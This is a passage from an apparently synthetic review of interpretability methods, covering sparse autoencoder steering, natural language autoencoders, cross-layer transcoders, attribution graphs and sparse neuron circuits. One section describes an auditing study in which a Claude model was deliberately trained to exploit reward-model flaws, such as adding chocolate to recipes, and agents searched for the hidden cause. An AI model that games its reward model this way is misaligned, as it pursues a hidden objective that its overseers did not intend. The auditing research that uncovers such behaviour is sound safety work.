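
Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the SAEs did badly partly because their latents had poor labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, the finetuning method, had in AxBench.

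Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still scored higher overall. SAEs came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, so the gap was mostly in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because the paper takes LoRA's score from AxBench and doesn't rerun LoRA on its own concepts. More importantly, it tests only concepts for which it had already found a promising latent. The results show that some latents are good for steering, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for every concept a user might need. The method also requires labelled data, which could be used to find a direction without an SAE.

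CLaS-Bench makes a closer comparison, between a plain direction and its SAE counterpart, by using each to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A standard method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on other text from the average on text in that language and adds the result during generation. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this method scored 84.5 for using the right language and staying relevant, while the SAE version scored 42.3. If the SAE version is built only from latents, it omits any difference between languages in the reconstruction error. That could explain part of the gap, but the two methods' best settings used different layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE.

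Leaving information out can also help with steering. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary concept directions and used an SAE to strengthen the latents that best separated positive from negative examples. This raised steering success by 4% to 16% across six concepts. An SAE can therefore be useful for filtering a concept direction even if it is a poor replacement for one.

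### Useful but unfaithful, faithful but useless

As the three-number example showed, a latent can steer a model without being part of its normal computation. The way researchers make an edit can also mislead them. If z is the original list of latents and z′ the edited one, they could replace the activation with the new reconstruction, Dz′ + b. But this also deletes the reconstruction error, so the output might change even if the edit itself had no effect. Jørgensen and Hansen avoided this by keeping the error, which is the same as using

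h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This isolates the effect of the edit but can still produce an activation that the model would never produce by itself.

A latent can also match a real variable in the model but be nearly useless for control. Suppose a model answers in French when the sum of four features is at least 3, and each feature has strength 1 in French text and 0 in English text. A perfect SAE would have one latent for each feature. Setting one latent to 1 raises the sum only to 1, so the model keeps answering in English. Adding the difference in means between French and English text raises all four features together, so the sum reaches 4 and the model answers in French. A steering test would therefore favour the difference in means, even though it isn't a separate variable in the model and the SAE's latents are.

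A third question is whether a latent has a clear meaning. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared how interpretable 90 SAEs were with how useful they were for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen report that the study found some correlation between the two, strongest for very sparse JumpReLU SAEs. In their own experiments, sparsity made little difference to steering.

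So the practical results neither refute the theory of sparse features nor show that SAEs have found the right ones. But plain directions often steer the model at least as well as SAE latents do, which undermines the common argument that SAEs must have found the model's own variables because their latents can steer it.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs can reply that probing and steering benchmarks don't test whether SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, which they can do because they need no labels. The benchmarks specify the concept in advance, and anyone with labelled examples of it can find a direction for it directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They recommend starting with ordinary probes for known targets and using SAEs when a reusable list of features helps with discovery.

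The best practical argument for SAEs is that researchers can read through the latents to find out what a model represents, without knowing which concepts to look for. But this use makes the SAE's omissions more important, because a researcher looking for a known concept will notice if it has no latent, while one reading through the latents won't notice what is missing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Anthropic researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model that scored it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. SAEs trained on general data revealed features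 for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them, and they didn't reliably help the agent find the root cause. In earlier work, an SAE had helped when its training data included the documents about the study, which suggests that SAEs can miss a concept that is rare in their training data.

### Explaining activations in words

The method that did help in this test, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't use sparse features. It has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that gives a small reconstruction error. Without preparation, this training produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on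 summaries written by another Claude model.

Like an SAE, an NLA forces an activation through a bottleneck and needs no labels for individual concepts. But its bottleneck is text of up to about 500 tokens, so the NLA isn't limited to a fixed dictionary and could describe information that the model doesn't store as directions. The NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. That figure isn't directly comparable with an SAE's, because the NLA's text is itself the explanation, whereas researchers still have to interpret an SAE's latents.

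In the auditing test, agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. The NLA's output sometimes even named the Oxford study. But the NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained information about the study. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward-model bias.

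NLAs have also produced hypotheses that researchers could check. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA explanations suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

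The main weakness of NLAs is that they make things up. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in other models, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour.

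In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king could still indicate to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history. Training never compares this description with one that names the right king.

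*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one publicly released NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. Explanations of the right activation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But against copies with one false claim added or substituted, the original explanations won only 60.2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the difference could be noise. The test also assumed that the original explanations were true, which they may not always have been. Still, it shows how an explanation can identify an activation very well and be unreliable about its details.

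NLAs and SAEs both learn by reconstruction, which can succeed even when the description is wrong, whether that description is a list of latents or a paragraph of text. An SAE calculates each latent with a simple formula that researchers can inspect, while an NLA's verbaliser is a language model that could add its own inferences. NLAs also take much more compute to run, because they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. Neither method, used on a single layer, explains how the model gets from one activation to the next.

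## Do small circuits show how the model computes?

Researchers trace circuits to explain how a model gets from one activation to the next, and some of these circuits are very small. A few hundred neurons can be enough for a grammatical task in a model that has hundreds of thousands, and a dozen parts can be enough for a programming task in a specially trained model. Whether this means the model produces its answer with those parts alone depends on the prompts and on what researchers do with everything outside the circuit.

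### Tracing a prompt through transcoders

SAE latents are hard to build circuits from because an MLP lies between one layer's latents and the next layer's, and its neurons combine many latents at once. A transcoder avoids this problem because it approximates the MLP itself, using a few active latents to predict the MLP's output from its input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the latents aₗ and the predicted MLP output ŷₗ are

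aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ, summed over layers k up to l

Training minimises the squared error in ŷₗ, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, an average of 235 of which were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. Excluding the easiest prompts lowered this figure, but the CLT alone is clearly an incomplete account of the model.

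To study a single prompt, they therefore build a more accurate copy, the local replacement model. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt, and add error nodes that supply whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the CLT is right, because the error nodes correct any mistake it makes.

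Freezing these quantities makes the influence of one latent on another easy to calculate:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, suppose latent t reads the direction (1, 2), and latent s has an activation of 3 and writes (1, 0.5) at the same token. The weight is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the edge is 3 × 2 = 6. If s is at an earlier token instead, and a head copies its output unchanged with an attention weight of 0.4, the edge is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The edges into t, including those from error nodes, add up to the input to t's activation function.

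An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt, from the input tokens through the latents to the output. It can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

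Lindsey and colleagues sorted the graph's latents into groups by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming latents together lead to latents that promote "Austin". The researchers conclude that the model steps from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, alongside some shortcut reasoning.

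They then tested the graph on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a model that had simply memorised "Austin" as the answer to a question about Dallas would probably not name California's capital after the swap.

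However, some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so latents before that layer have to respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Those changes don't always match the graph as closely. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the graph handles the last digits and others handle the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to itself to get the last digit but keeping the approximate size of the original sum. By the same logic, inhibiting the latents for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

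### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made this prediction more likely, so it leaves out the most important step, which is how the head located that token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the right year for the end of World War II from a list of options, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

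*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. But *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, still lists frozen attention among its limitations.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. In one test, the researchers asked for malware in garbled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues measure this problem by calculating the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. For one example prompt, the share was 61% with a CLT and 37% with separate transcoders for each layer.

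Sparsity causes a third omission. The graphs show only active latents, but a latent can matter because something suppressed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar people and things suppress latents that promote declining to answer. Explaining why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. Researchers can add inactive latents to the graph, but they first need to guess which of the millions are relevant.

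The CLT may also reach the right output by different steps than the model does. In a graph based on per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other over many layers. The CLT replaced this chain with a few early latents that write directly to later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model does repeat this step across layers, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

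Imitating each MLP well also doesn't guarantee that the whole replacement works. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with replacements built from the models' own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two neuron-based versions, but the transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than any neuron-based version did. According to the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

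### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons work as well as learned latents, researchers can trace circuits without training a dictionary or adding error nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has".

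They measured this preference, m, as the difference between the two verbs' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. To test a circuit, they mean-ablated everything outside it, which means fixing each neuron at its average value. They then calculated two scores from averages of m over the test prompts:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

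completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is set to its average value. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 logits, and the preference is 0 with no neurons. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves a preference of 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

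About 200 neurons were enough to bring both scores close to perfect. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues count each one separately at each token, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the candidates.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output instead of the neurons' own activations. The output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, along axes with no special status. If one neuron adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the output, a circuit built from output entries needs all four to capture that contribution, while a circuit built from activations needs only one number. In the experiment, circuits made from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs.

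The remaining difference between neurons and SAEs came from the method used to find important neurons. A standard method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's value in steps from its value on a singular sentence to its value on the plural counterpart, and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the activation function, and needs only one gradient calculation.

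RelP also corrects for gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. If g = 3 and u = 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 3 × 2 for g and 2 × 3 for u, or 12 in total, so RelP halves both results. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as those made from SAE latents. The final tests used the original model, so the freezing affected only which neurons the researchers chose.

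This contradicts the impression given by Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons. But they set weak neurons to zero in that comparison to make the remaining ones easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues point out that the comparison didn't include the same tracing method with all the neurons in place.

The main result still comes from a narrow task. All the sentences follow four templates, and the 40 test pairs for each template resemble the 300 used to find the circuit. The score depends only on whether the model favors the singular or the plural form of one verb. Attention also keeps working throughout, so the 200 neurons don't have to move information from the subject to the verb by themselves. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results on the same task, so the results are less likely to be specific to Llama.

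A circuit with few neurons can also have many connections. When Arora and colleagues removed edges as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons for a faithfulness above 0.8. Some of the neurons are also hard to understand. One of the highest-scoring neurons responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task, but the automatic label for another is about production processes in the chemical industry.

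Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with Llama's neurons. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups similar to those in Claude. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activity altered the model's answer as the group's role suggested. The intermediate "Texas" step is therefore probably not just an artifact of the transcoder. However, if latents and neurons give similar circuits, finding a small circuit can't show which are the model's real units.

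### Circuits in weight-sparse models

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues avoid some of these problems, because most possible connections don't exist. To find a circuit, the researchers learn which nodes to keep and fix the others at their average values over the pretraining data. The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier is an average over 20 simple Python tasks.

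The 12-node circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type, and the model predicts the matching mark. Removing only the few nodes in a task's circuit severely damages performance.

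A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that lengthening a nested list could fool the model into treating it as flat, because the extra tokens lower the average. In a simplified example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10.

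Gao and colleagues found that the sparse model makes this mistake on long lists, even with the whole network running, and that dense models of similar ability do too. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a high faithfulness score, because the long lists differ from the examples used to find the circuit. It suggests that the dense models also use some kind of average, but doesn't show that they compute it with a similarly small circuit.

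However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

To learn about existing dense models, researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They also trained the sparse model and bridges so that when part of the computation ran in each model, the predictions nearly matched those of the dense model alone.

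The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges can therefore find directions that control a dense model, but it is unclear whether the dense model uses the same steps as the sparse one.

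### How the ablation changes the circuit

The effect of removing everything outside a circuit depends on the values that replace the removed parts. Suppose a model uses one neuron to represent that a verb should come next and another to represent whether the subject is plural. In a set of agreement prompts, a verb always comes next, so the first neuron always outputs 1. Fixing it at its average over these prompts changes nothing, so the smallest circuit leaves it out. But if the neuron outputs 1 on only 10% of ordinary text and 0 on the rest, its average there is 0.1. Fixing it at 0.1 on the agreement prompts could badly disrupt the model's predictions, in which case the circuit would have to include it.

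Arora and colleagues replace removed activations with their average over the task's prompts, while Gao and colleagues use the average over pretraining text, so the two papers' circuit sizes would not be directly comparable even if the models were the same. In some tests, Arora and colleagues set the removed neurons to zero instead, and neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits. This supports their claim about which units give smaller circuits, though the ablation method may still affect which neurons are in each circuit.

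A circuit can also seem more faithful than it is because faithfulness is a ratio of averages. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 logits on each of two prompts, and the preference is 0 with no neurons. If the circuit gives 8 on one prompt and 0 on the other, it averages 4 and gets a perfect faithfulness of 1, even though it is off by 4 logits on each prompt. Reporting the error for each prompt would show this.

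Redundant paths cause a different error. If a model has two paths to the same answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1. But removing that circuit leaves the other path working, so the circuit's completeness will also be 1 instead of 0. This is a good reason to report both scores. By themselves, neither a successful circuit nor a failed ablation shows that the model has only one mechanism.

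### When the smallest circuit is misleading

Parts can look redundant when they aren't. In the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues sometimes removed parts that seemed to duplicate others and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate. They considered this harmless there, but warned that it can hide superposition.

The networks that Newgas trained to compute ANDs show how this could happen. If only two particular inputs are ever on, one neuron from each of the pair's four groups is enough to compute their AND, once its output is strengthened, and all the other neurons look redundant. But if a third input is on and the first two are off, the four neurons can give 0.6 instead of 0 with the weights from the earlier example. The full network avoids such errors by averaging over many neurons, and the small circuit leaves out that averaging.

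Some researchers object to searching for the smallest circuit because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for using few parts. The smallest set of parts that reproduces an answer may not be the set the model uses. If every attention head contributes to an answer, a correct explanation should include every head, and a search that finds no small circuit may be correct.

Defenders of sparsity reply that, at least with known methods, a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons only if few of those functions are in use at once. This is a reasonable argument for some sparsity, but "few" can still be a large number. Even 5% of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons is more than 1,800. The argument is also about functions rather than neurons, and each function could involve many neurons, as in Newgas's networks.

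Patching, which copies part of one activation into another, can mislead by changing the output through a route the model wasn't using. In the three-number example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, a patch did this by moving a signal from the first number into the second.

Copying the numbers separately exposes the mistake in this example. Copying the first doesn't change the output because no later step uses it, and copying the second doesn't because it is zero in both inputs. Copying the third changes the output from 0 to 1, so the real route goes through the third number. In a language model, it is harder to know how to divide up a direction, and later nonlinear steps can make the combined effect of two changes differ from the sum of their separate effects.

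This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment than to a test that checks only the output, because the "California" latents were active in an ordinary prompt and inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the predicted intermediate latents. But some swaps involving places other than US states needed stronger edits, and stronger edits make the activations less like those the model produces by itself. Gao and colleagues also say that mean ablation isn't enough to fully establish a circuit. They recommend a version of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

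### What the weights say about a latent

Another way to find out what a latent does is to look at the weights, which don't depend on a choice of prompts. In principle, one could map the whole replacement model by multiplying the direction each latent writes by the direction every other latent reads. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many of the strongest connections made no sense. Because millions of directions share the same residual stream, two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Adding data on which latents are active together made the connections clearer, but this favours latents that activate each other and can miss those that suppress each other.

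In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ask the simpler question of which words should activate an SAE latent and which words it should promote. For the first, they compare the direction the latent reads with the vectors of all input tokens. For the second, they compare the direction it writes with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, for instance, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top tokens are closely related, as these are.

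In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents were classed as semantic based on the words they promote. This share depends on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median values of one layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents promoted a coherent set of words, but more than half of those in the last layer did. Latents that responded to a coherent set of input words were common only in the early layers.

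Liu and Deng tested these predictions by removing single latents from the SAE's reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top word more than removing a non-semantic latent of matching size did. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for semantic latents and at most 0.13 logits for non-semantic latents.

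Liu and Deng chose latents that write towards particular words, and tested each one on the prompt that activated it most strongly. The results confirm that the latents do what their weights suggest, but those choices made the test fairly easy.

The other latents may still be useful or meaningful. A latent for sarcasm would probably fail the test because no small set of related words expresses it. A latent can also change which earlier tokens a later attention head attends to, or make its own token more likely to receive attention, without promoting any particular word. Liu and Deng measure this by comparing the direction a latent writes with the query and key matrices of the next layer, and find that latents participate in attention most in the middle layers. The text that activates a latent can't reveal this role. The comparison covers only the next attention layer, so tracing a latent's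 effects through the rest of the network still requires running the model on particular inputs.
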